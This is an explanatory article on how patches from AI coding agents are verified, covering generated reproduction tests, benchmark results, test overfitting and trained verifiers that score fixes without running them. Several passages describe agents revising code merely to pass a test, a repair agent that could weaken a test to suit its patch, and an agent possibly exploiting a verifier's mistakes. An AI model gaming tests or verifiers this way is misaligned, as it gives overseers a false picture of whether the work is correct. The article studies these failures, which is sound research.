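# Revised patch
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

JSON cannot represent every Python value. If a dictionary uses a pair of values as a key, `json.dumps` raises an error, and the patch returns the placeholder for an empty field, so the page doesn't show the value. The developers' withheld test includes such a dictionary and checks that it appears in Python's notation, so the patch fails. The patch passes the generated test because that test checks only one ordinary value.

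A test can also be too strict. Suppose an issue reports that a function accepts dates in month 13, and the model writes this test:

```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="month must be 1 to 12"):
    parse_date("2026-13-01")
```

The test fails on the buggy code, which raises no error, and passes with a reference patch that happens to use this message. A patch that raises `ValueError("invalid month: 13")` fixes the bug equally well, but the test rejects it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers, therefore instructs the agent to check an error's type and not its exact message. Here that means deleting the `match` argument. The looser test would accept a patch that raises `ValueError` for every date, so it needs a second test that checks a valid date.

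*Decided or Open?* (2026), a study of Java patches, used a similar rule. It marked a candidate as wrong when a generated test passed on the developers' fix and failed on the candidate, with some exceptions set in advance. These included differences in the text of an error message and in output that the specification leaves open, such as the order of an unordered collection.

### Trying generated tests on 82,579 patches

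In *SWEPATCHTEST*, published in October 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on a benchmark of 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a collection of long, original programming tasks. A model screened out tasks whose official tests were too weak or too closely tied to the reference patch, and people reviewed the results. Lu and colleagues then removed issues that a panel of models could reproduce consistently, which makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary sample of issues.

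The patches come from 23 models working in various coding agents. Lu and colleagues ran the official tests on every patch and labeled it correct if it passed. They dropped near-duplicates and kept at most 128 correct and 128 wrong patches per task. This left 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches, an average of about 45 and 89 per task.

Each model under evaluation writes a set of tests for each issue. Lu and colleagues run the tests on the buggy code, with the reference patch, and with each of the other patches. They report three measures:

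- **Reproduction** is the share of tasks on which the tests meet the fail-then-pass rule.
- **Rejection of wrong patches** is the share of a task's wrong patches on which at least one test fails, averaged over all tasks.
- **Acceptance of correct patches** is the share of a task's correct patches on which every test passes, averaged over all tasks.

Runs without a clear result, such as timeouts, receive no credit. The joint rate is the share of tasks on which the tests reproduce the issue, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one.

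| Model | Reproduces the issue | Rejects wrong patches | Accepts correct patches | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |
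| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 53.6% | 3.7% |

The joint rate is strict because a single misjudged patch fails the whole task, and tasks have 133 patches on average. A larger pool of patches would lower the rate further. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the two Claude models is too small to be statistically significant. The separate rates are a better guide to how the tests would work as verifiers.

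Every model in the table was better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones, partly because a broken test rejects every patch. Kimi K3's tests rejected every wrong patch on 49% of tasks but reproduced the issue on only 33%. So on at least 16% of tasks, they rejected all the wrong patches without being valid reproduction tests, most likely because they also failed with the reference patch. Tests from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, were more balanced, rejecting 74% of wrong patches and accepting 76% of correct ones, but the model's joint rate was only 5.5%.

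The balance between accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones also varies by collection. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of wrong ones. On DeepSWE, they accepted 34% of correct patches and rejected 97% of wrong ones. The collections differ in several ways, so the length of DeepSWE's tasks may not explain the difference in results.

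A single test can both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. The web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test for this issue failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference patch. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labeled wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. Overall, it rejected 66% of the wrong patches for this issue and accepted 49% of the correct ones. But the issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses, so some of the patches labeled wrong may be legitimate fixes.

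Generated verifiers for other kinds of work also tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the verifiers that Zhang, Bai and colleagues generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmarks' own verifiers more often had the opposite problem, accepting wrong solutions. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, agreement between the generated and official verdicts was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patches being judged were artificial: the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. An agent's plausible but wrong fix is usually harder to detect, so 0.72 probably overstates how well the generated tests would judge real fixes.

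### Training on tests that judge patches well

Lu and colleagues also used their measures to choose training examples. They trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, on examples of agents repairing code. For comparison, they trained three more versions with test-writing examples added. The first got 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) of examples whose tests reproduced the issue. The second got the same amount from the same pool, but chosen by how well the tests rejected wrong patches and accepted correct ones. The third got twice as much data chosen this way, partly from a larger pool.

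| Training examples | Reproduces the issue | Rejects wrong patches | Accepts correct patches | Joint rate | Issues fixed, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 8.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| Plus tests chosen by reproduction | 39.3% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests chosen by rejection and acceptance | 40.4% | 64.4% | 50.3% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| Plus twice as many of these | 41.2% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 71.8% |

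With the same amount of data, choosing examples by rejection and acceptance improved those two rates by five to six points but hardly changed reproduction. Learning to write tests also made the model better at fixing bugs, but the choice of examples accounted for only 0.8 points of that gain. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the difference between the two selection methods is statistically significant.

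### What a passing test is worth

Suppose 40% of an agent's patches are correct, and a generated test accepts 80% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, the test accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. An accepted patch is therefore correct 32 times in 50, or 64% of the time. In general:

Share of accepted patches that are correct = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

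Here p is the share of all patches that are correct, a is the share of correct patches that the test accepts, and b is the share of wrong patches that it accepts.

The chance that an accepted patch is correct depends on the agent as well as the test. If only 10% of an agent's patches are correct, 23% of those that pass the test are correct, and if 70% are correct, the same test raises the share to 86%. A passing test is therefore weakest as evidence on hard issues, where most patches are wrong.

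Based on the averages from SWEPatchTest, if 40% of an agent's patches are correct, a patch that passes GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be correct about 75% of the time, compared with about 66% for Claude Opus 4.8's tests. But GPT-5.6-sol's tests would reject half of the correct patches, while Claude Opus 4.8's would reject only about a quarter. The stricter tests suit a maintainer who wants few bad patches. The looser ones may be better when the agent has produced only one correct patch, because they are less likely to reject it.

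More tests help only under certain conditions. The table shows several tests applied to the same 100 patches. Each test accepts 80% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones.

| Rule for accepting a patch | Correct patches accepted (of 40) | Wrong patches accepted (of 60) | Accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Pass two tests that make the same mistakes | 32 | 18 | 64% |
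| Pass two tests whose mistakes are unrelated | 26 | 5 | 83% |
| Pass all of ten tests whose mistakes are unrelated | 4 | 0 | almost 100% |
| Pass at least six of those ten tests | 39 | 3 | 93% |

A second test is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tests that one model writes from one issue often repeat the same misreading, so real sets of tests fall between the second and third rows. Wu and colleagues point out that if a patch must pass every test to be accepted, adding tests can never increase the number of patches accepted from a fixed set. As imperfect tests are added, this rule soon rejects nearly every correct patch. Counting how many tests each patch passes, instead of requiring it to pass them all, avoids this problem.

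The quality of each added test matters too. If a second test accepts correct and wrong patches equally often, requiring it discards some correct patches, and the share of surviving patches that are correct stays at 64%. A toxic test, which passes wrong patches and fails correct ones, lowers that share. If it accepts 30% of correct patches and 80% of wrong ones, requiring it brings the share back down to 40%, its level before any testing. R2E-Gym, a 2025 project on hybrid verifiers, found such tests and measured how often they occur.

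### Choosing among an agent's patches

*Agentless* (2024) describes an early system that used generated tests to choose a patch. Agentless samples up to 40 patches for an issue and narrows them down in four steps:

1. It runs the repository's existing tests, leaving out any that the model expects a correct fix to change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest.
2. It runs a generated reproduction test and keeps the patches that pass.
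3. If no patch passes, it assumes that the test may be wrong and goes back to the patches from the first step.
4. It removes differences in formatting, groups identical patches, and submits one from the largest group.

The third step protects against a test that rejects every patch, but not against one that accepts a few wrong patches and rejects the correct ones. The vote in the last step doesn't depend on what the patches do. As Jiang and colleagues note, it favors whatever the model tends to write, so a common mistake can beat a rare correct fix.

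Also in 2024, Mündler and colleagues tested a filter of this kind. They had the agent SWE-Agent write tests and kept only the patches that made one of those tests go from failing to passing. Of the patches kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter. However, Wu and colleagues point out that the filter kept only 20% of the correct patches, so someone with a single patch per issue would have lost most of their correct fixes.

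Later filters discarded fewer correct patches. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes an experiment that filtered patches from 22 leading systems using tests from Otter++, the predecessor of e-Otter++. The filter discarded a patch only if all five generated tests failed on it. Of the patches it kept, 65% to 92% were correct, depending on the system. But it kept only 30% to 41% of the correct patches, because for more than half of the issues none of the five tests was a valid reproduction test. With the better tests from e-Otter++, the filter kept 48% to 73% of the correct patches.

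A score can use weak evidence that a filter would throw away. Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter open model from the company Moonshot AI, writes both patches and tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, have it generate 40 of each for every issue. They drop the tests that don't fail on the buggy code, run every patch against all the remaining ones, and pick the patch with the highest score:

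S_i = Σ_j FP(i, j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i, j) / Σ_j P(j)

Each generated test j is a change to a project test file that also contains existing tests. F(j) is the number of tests in that file that fail on the buggy code, and P(j) is the number that pass. FP(i, j) is how many of those failing tests pass after patch i is applied, and PP(i, j) is how many of the passing tests still pass. The left half of the score measures how much of the reported bug a patch fixes, and the right half how much existing behavior it preserves.

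Suppose the files contain 50 failing reproduction tests and 1,000 passing regression tests. Patch A fixes 45 of the failures but breaks 10 of the passing tests, for a score of 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89. Patch B fixes 40 and breaks nothing, for a score of 0.80 + 1.00 = 1.80. Patch A ranks higher, even though it would fail SWE-bench if any of the 10 broken tests were among the withheld regression tests. Each reproduction test carries more weight because there are fewer of them, so one wrong generated test can outweigh several existing developer-written tests that are probably right.

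The method still works well on average. Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Three patches and three tests beat a majority vote among 40 patches, so even a few tests provide information that voting doesn't. But the model's Pass@30 was 73.8%, so a correct patch was often available when the score selected a wrong one. Selecting with 40 tests achieved at most about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

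### Revising a patch until the test passes

An agent can also use a failed test to improve its patch. Passing the test is then weaker evidence that the patch is correct, because the agent changed the code specifically to pass it. Ahmed and colleagues studied this on the 449 issues of TDD-Bench Verified, using patches from Agentless and tests from e-Otter++. They call it test overfitting when a patch passes the generated test but fails the withheld ones.

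Overfitting was common even before any revision. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the withheld tests. With the weaker GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. A weak generated test can pass a wrong patch, but withheld tests that are too narrow may also have rejected some correct patches. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate these causes.

They then had the model revise the 220 Claude cases in which the first patch had failed. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model saw the test, the relevant code and the error logs, and decided whether to change the code or the test. It nearly always changed the code. In 22 cases the test eventually passed, but 14 of those patches failed the withheld tests. This raised the overall share of wrong patches among those that passed from 21.8% to 25.5% (64 of 251). For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%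 (71 of 198).

Revision had a small net benefit of five issues, because one of the eight good patches had already been correct and revision broke two others that had been correct. Revision was probably not the only cause of the 14 bad patches, though. The first attempt had failed on all these issues, so they were probably harder than average, and a passing test is weaker evidence on hard issues even without revision.

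Even when Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing patches were wrong. When they also withheld the additional hints about the bug, 8 of 14 were wrong. A perfect reproduction test does not guarantee a correct patch either. When they gave the model the developers' own tests for the bug, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them (5.8%) still broke existing behavior.

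One possible warning sign of an overfitted patch was low test coverage of the changed lines. The generated tests ran every changed line in more than half of the correct patches, but the median coverage for overfitted patches was below 80%. Code that an agent has added and no test has run therefore deserves a closer look.

### Giving the test to a separate agent

An agent that writes both the patch and the test may overlook the same edge case in both. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two agents, which use the same open model, Qwen-3.5-35B, but are trained separately for their roles. The test agent sees only the issue and the buggy code. The repair agent can't change the test, so it can't weaken it to suit its patch. Both agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

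Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 trajectories from the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each test runs on the buggy code, with the reference patch, and on up to eight other patches already labeled correct or wrong. Its accuracy on those patches is:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected)

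| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| Doesn't fail on the buggy code, or fails with the reference patch | 0 |
| Reproduces the issue, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reproduces the issue, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Reproduces the issue, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

A test that reproduces the issue but accepts all eight patches has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and receives a reward of 0.2. If four patches are correct and four are wrong, a test that accepts all the correct ones and rejects three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and receives 0.5. A test receives the full reward only if it classifies every patch correctly. A successful attempt receives half as much if it takes over eight more steps than the shortest attempt at the same issue.

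On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model reproduced 22.2% of the issues. Imitation raised this to 39.6% and reinforcement learning to 62.2%. GPT-5.6-sol reached 87.8% without special training, compared with 70.3% for ReProAgent with the smaller GPT-5-mini, although the two studies used slightly different sets of issues. This training used only Python code. The trained model reproduced 66.7% of issues in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but only 2.4% in Java.

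The repair loop begins after the repair agent writes its first patch. If the patch passes the test, the agent submits it immediately. Otherwise, the agent sees the test's output but not its code, and has up to five rounds to revise the patch. It may submit a patch that still fails if it concludes that the test is wrong. If the test agent can't produce a test that fails on the buggy code, the repair agent submits its first patch unchanged.

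One Django issue shows the loop working well. A function was supposed to raise an error if the argument `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only under the condition `if real_apps`, so it skipped the check for an empty list, which Python treats as false. The generated test called the function with an empty list and failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

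How much the loop helps depends on who writes the test. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Withheld fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

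Tests from the untrained model led the repair agent to change correct patches, and its success rate dropped by almost four points. Tests from the trained model added three to four points. Generated tests therefore seem to become useful to this repair agent at a reproduction rate somewhere between 22% and 62%. Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent alone. More than half of that gain came from training the repair agent, which raised the success rate of its first patches by 7.1 points. The full system also uses more computation, and Tao and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that uses the same amount of computation to make additional attempts.

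These gains are roughly consistent with the small benefit Ahmed and colleagues found. Their tests came from e-Otter++, which reproduces about 63% of issues, nearly the same rate as the trained Qwen model. Revision improved their results by 1.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the untrained repair agent here. Keeping the test fixed and separate may explain part of the difference, but the models and agents also differed.

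Even a strong model's tests help little when an issue requires many changes. GPT-5.6-sol solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without tests and 85.7% with its own tests. On SWE-bench Pro, its score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the withheld fail-to-pass tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little of what these issues require. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified, while the test agent writes tests for a single behavior.

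## How does a trained model score a fix without running it?

An execution-free verifier reads an issue and an agent's work as text and returns a score. One such verifier raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 attempts per issue. Training these verifiers still requires tests from other repositories, and the benefit of using them shrinks as agents improve.

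### A yes-or-no question

The standard design comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The verifier's input is one long text containing the issue, the agent's commands, their output and the final patch. The verifier then outputs a single token (a word or piece of a word), YES or NO, to indicate whether the agent resolved the issue.

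A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the score uses these probabilities instead of the answer itself:

Score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. The score can rank two patches even when the answer to both is YES.

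Pan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2,636 trajectories from SWE-Gym tasks, half of them successful. Training makes the model more likely to answer YES after a successful trajectory and NO after a failed one. The agent under test solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue, 29.8% when the verifier picked from 8 attempts, and 32.0% when it picked from 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

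The training trajectories came partly from the agent itself and partly from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a comparison that used a different fine-tuning method, training the verifier on this mixture led to a success rate of about 27% with eight attempts. With a verifier trained only on the stronger models' trajectories, the rate leveled off at around 22%, perhaps because the agent's own failures looked different from the stronger models' failures.

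An execution-free verifier doesn't run code, but the agent whose fix it scores may have. In these experiments the agent worked in a repository that built, so its trajectory could include error messages and test output. In a repository that doesn't build, the trajectory has much less of this evidence, and the verifier may well be less accurate.

### The labels still come from tests

Training the verifier requires labels showing which trajectories succeeded, and Pan and colleagues produced them by running the tests in SWE-Gym's repositories. The trained verifier needs no tests for the repository it judges, but its training depended on thousands of other issues that had tests and working environments.

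Errors in those tests, such as the overly strict ones that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, become errors in the labels. Some of these errors are close to random to the verifier, because the exact wording a test requires can't be predicted from the issue. A large training set can average them out. Tests that regularly accept half-finished fixes are more harmful, because they train the verifier to rate such fixes as good.

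In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) removed every issue that none of their agents had solved, reasoning that the test was probably unfair or the description too vague. This filter also removes issues that are just hard, and it keeps issues with narrow tests if a few attempts happened to pass them.

The repositories are also a narrow sample. SWE-Gym covers 11 and SWE-RM's training data covers about 170, all with usable tests. Any claim that a verifier works equally well on projects that never had tests is therefore mostly extrapolation.

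### Scaling up the design

SWE-RM keeps the YES/NO question but changes almost everything else. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories and used the usable ones, about 100,000, to train a model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of which are active at a time. They sampled 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue from two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Using SWE-RM to select among the attempts raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max.

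Verifiers trained on more than about 20,000 trajectories generally got better results as the number of candidate patches grew. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes got worse results, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to get the highest score and be chosen. Beyond 25,000 trajectories, selection improved little, but calibration kept improving. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

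With the amount of training data fixed, two successful trajectories for every failed one gave the best overall results. The ratio affected calibration much more than selection. With eight failures per success, the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349 on Flash's attempts and from 0.121 to 0.541 on Max's, while the share of issues solved fell by less than two percentage points. A verifier trained mostly on failures probably learns to predict failure too often for these agents, since Flash succeeds about half the time and Max two-thirds of the time. If so, the 2:1 ratio suits strong agents but could make the verifier overconfident about a weak one.

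**Sources of trajectories.** Mixing attempts by the agent's own model with attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 raised AUC for both agents, to 0.804 from at most 0.785 on Flash and to 0.751 from at most 0.728 on Max. Selection improved by one point on Flash and got slightly worse on Max, but one point is only five issues, so these differences may be due to chance.

A model's context length limits how many tokens it can read at once, and agents' trajectories are long. Attempts that don't fit receive no score, so the verifier can't choose them. The table shows the effect on a model that, judging by its success rates, appears to be Qwen3-Coder-Max.

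| Longest trajectory the verifier can read | Share of trajectories scored | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 tokens | 100% | 74.4% |

At 32,000 tokens, the limit of SWE-Gym's verifier, choosing among attempts barely improves on Max's single-attempt rate of 67.0%. Difficult issues, where this choice matters most, also tend to have longer trajectories.

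### The same AUC, ten points apart

SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM have nearly equal AUCs on Flash's attempts, at 0.776 and 0.783. But when each picked one of 32 attempts per issue, the attempts SWE-Gym's verifier chose solved 51.2% of issues, no better than a single attempt, while those SWE-RM chose solved 62.0%.

This can happen because Shum and colleagues compute AUC by pooling all 16,000 attempts, 32 for each of 500 issues, and comparing every correct attempt with every wrong one. About half of Flash's attempts are correct, which makes roughly 64 million pairs. A single issue contributes at most 256 pairs, when 16 of its attempts are correct and 16 are wrong. So at most 128,000 pairs, or 0.2% of the total, compare two attempts at the same issue. Choosing a patch depends only on those comparisons, and they hardly affect the pooled AUC.

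A verifier can therefore achieve a high AUC by recognizing which issues are easy. Suppose there are two issues with four patches each, and two verifiers score them as follows:

| Patches | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy issue, three correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Easy issue, one wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard issue, one correct | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard issue, three wrong | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 |

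Pairing each of the four correct patches with each of the four wrong ones gives 16 pairs. If a tie counts as half, each verifier gets 12 of the 16 right, for an AUC of 0.75. But Verifier X gives every patch for an issue the same score, so it picks at random and solves one of the two issues on average, while Verifier Y solves both.

The context limit is another likely cause. SWE-RM lost seven points when its context was limited to 32,000 tokens, so the limit could account for most of the gap between the two verifiers. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

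Two verifiers can also improve selection by similar amounts but have different AUCs. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and only the version with the higher AUC worked as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Learning from the code that developers keep

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tried to reduce the dependence on tests by using records of real work with OpenHands. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares it finished. Their main measure of success is code survival:

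Code survival = the segment's lines still present in the merged code / all lines the segment added or changed

If an agent changes 40 lines and 30 of them remain when the developers merge the pull request, survival is 0.75. This label is noisy because developers can remove good code when the plan changes or miss bad code in a careless review. It is also rare, since Wang and colleagues could trace code to a merged pull request for only 4% of the segments.

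To use the other 96%, they had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment for 24 features, such as a misunderstood request, insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, called a critic, to predict these features and survival. They also added 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories, so some of the training signal still came from test results.

A critic trained on SWE-Gym alone had an AUC of 0.45 for predicting whether code would survive in real projects, slightly worse than guessing. The best critic trained on real work reached 0.69. Passing tests evidently differs from surviving in a codebase, though the conversations in real work also differ from benchmark tasks in other ways, such as users adding and changing requests as they go.

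Wang and colleagues gave each critic eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. They measured how well each critic chose among the attempts on the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Critic | AUC | Issues solved, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Trained on SWE-Gym only | 0.59 | 45.6% |
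| Real work, survival as a fraction, with the 24 features | 0.62 | 45.6% |
| Real work, full survival or not, without the features | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Real work, full survival or not, with the features | 0.62 | 73.8% |

Three critics with the same AUC produced success rates from 45.6% to 73.8%. They share a base model and context limit, so neither explains the gap.

The 73.8% covers only the 148 issues where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352, all eight attempts had the same outcome, so it made no difference which one was chosen. The 15.9-point gain on the 148 issues therefore equals a gain of 4.7 points on the whole benchmark.

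Mixing patches from two models also makes the task easier. The best critic beat a random pick by 3.9 points when choosing among four Sonnet attempts and by 2.6 points when choosing among four Opus attempts. Much of the larger gain on the combined pool could come from recognizing which model wrote a patch and favoring the stronger one. Always picking an Opus patch would be a fairer baseline than picking at random.

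The critic helped very little as a filter for training data. Wang and colleagues trained a coding model on the 3,673 segments that the critic ranked highest. The model solved 239 of 500 issues, compared with 233 before training. It solved 252 when trained instead on the same number of segments with full code survival.

### Comparing patches with one another

A verifier that reads trajectories becomes specialized to a particular agent's way of working. R4P, Xu and colleagues' verifier, doesn't use the trajectory. Its input is the issue and four candidate patches, with nothing from the repository beyond the lines in the patches. It reasons in writing, then lists the patches it classifies as correct.

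Comparing a patch with other candidate patches partly makes up for the missing context. For example, if one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another uses a method that returns a default value when the entry is missing, the difference suggests that a missing entry is a case worth checking. Patches that edit different files can also reveal parts of the code that a single patch leaves out. Without this comparison, models tend to accept too many wrong patches. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B judged 55.9% of patches correctly when it saw them one at a time and 61.9% when it saw them in groups of four.

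Reinforcement learning improved this further. The training patches were attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at SWE-Gym tasks, again with labels from the tests. R4P's reward is the share of the four patches that it judges correctly, or zero if its answer isn't in the required format. Guessing is less likely to earn the full reward this way, because a random guess is right half the time on one patch, but four random guesses are all right only one time in 16. Training was unstable when Xu and colleagues tried using one patch at a time.

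They tested R4P on 1,340 patches by four other agents, about half of them correct:

| Model | Patches judged correctly | Groups with all four judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 61.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 30.4% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 41.5% |

With special training, a fairly small model matched much larger general ones. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than any in the table. R4P's accuracy approaches 90% when the four patches it compares are very similar or very different, and it is generally higher for longer patches. Patches may be very similar because the issue is easy. If all four contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

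Xu and colleagues also trained an agent, Mini-SE, with R4P's verdict as its only reward. Mini-SE can search and edit code but never runs it. After just under 300 training steps, it solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, ten percentage points more than the same model before training. Using R4P to choose among 16 of Mini-SE's patches raised the rate to 32.8%. Mini-SE's SWE-bench results kept rising along with R4P's reward, which suggests that it was not just learning to exploit R4P's mistakes.

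Xu and colleagues trained the agent on issues from R2E-Gym, which has tests, but left the tests unused. They chose these issues to avoid other problems of untested projects, such as vague issues and pull requests that don't match them. R4P's usefulness on issues without tests is therefore unproven. Without a matching run that used the tests as the reward, it is also unclear how much R4P's errors hurt the agent's training. R4P doesn't change during that training, so its judgments may become less reliable as the agent's patches become less like the ones R4P learned from.

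### Predicting the test report

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the software environment with two language models. The first predicts what a command would print, and the second predicts which tests a finished patch would pass, writes a test report and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. To choose among patches, the system runs the second model three times on each patch and averages the verdicts. With eight candidates per issue, this raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%.

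That gain is much larger than other execution-free verifiers achieved on the same candidates, but SWE-World's second model receives far more information. Its input includes the fail-to-pass and regression tests, the reference patch, and an analysis that another model wrote from both. SWE-World therefore avoids building the repository but still needs tests, and it cannot choose among patches for a live issue. The verifier in Song and colleagues' experiment, the earlier example of Best@K, was also a SWE-World model with access to the tests, so that result overstates how well selection works without them.

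Two conventional verifiers, which answer YES or NO without seeing the tests, raised the same agent's score from 55.0% to 59.4% and 59.6%. This gain of four to five points with eight candidate fixes is a more realistic guide to what to expect on a live issue.

Even when given the tests and the reference patch, the 32-billion-parameter version judged only 75.4% of patches correctly, and about 22% of those it accepted were wrong. Tracing a patch's effect through a large codebase is hard without running the code. In a smaller trial with 4,000 training examples, having the model reason in writing before giving its report raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

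SWE-World is most useful when an old training task still has its tests but its environment no longer builds. Sun and colleagues collected about 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any of them. An agent trained on 5,700 successful trajectories from the simulated environment solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for an agent trained on the same number of trajectories from real containers.

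### Scoring with an ordinary model

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, skip the training and use a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. The judge sees two trajectories side by side and rates each on a 20-level scale. As in the YES/NO design, the method uses the probabilities behind the answer:

R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) × value(g)

Here p(g) is the probability that the judge assigns to level g. The sum over g gives the expected rating, and the method averages it over C criteria and K repetitions. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

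Expected ratings break ties. Suppose a judge using a 5-point scale assigns attempt A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and assigns attempt B a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would report 5 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.6 and 4.9. Kwok and colleagues repeated one such comparison 100 times, with one correct and one incorrect attempt at speeding up a database query. The ordinary 5-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so settling ties by coin flip would give about 56 correct choices. Expected ratings chose correctly 69 times and incorrectly 31 times on the same scale, and correctly 77 times and incorrectly 23 times on the 20-level scale. The ordinary judge never preferred the incorrect attempt.

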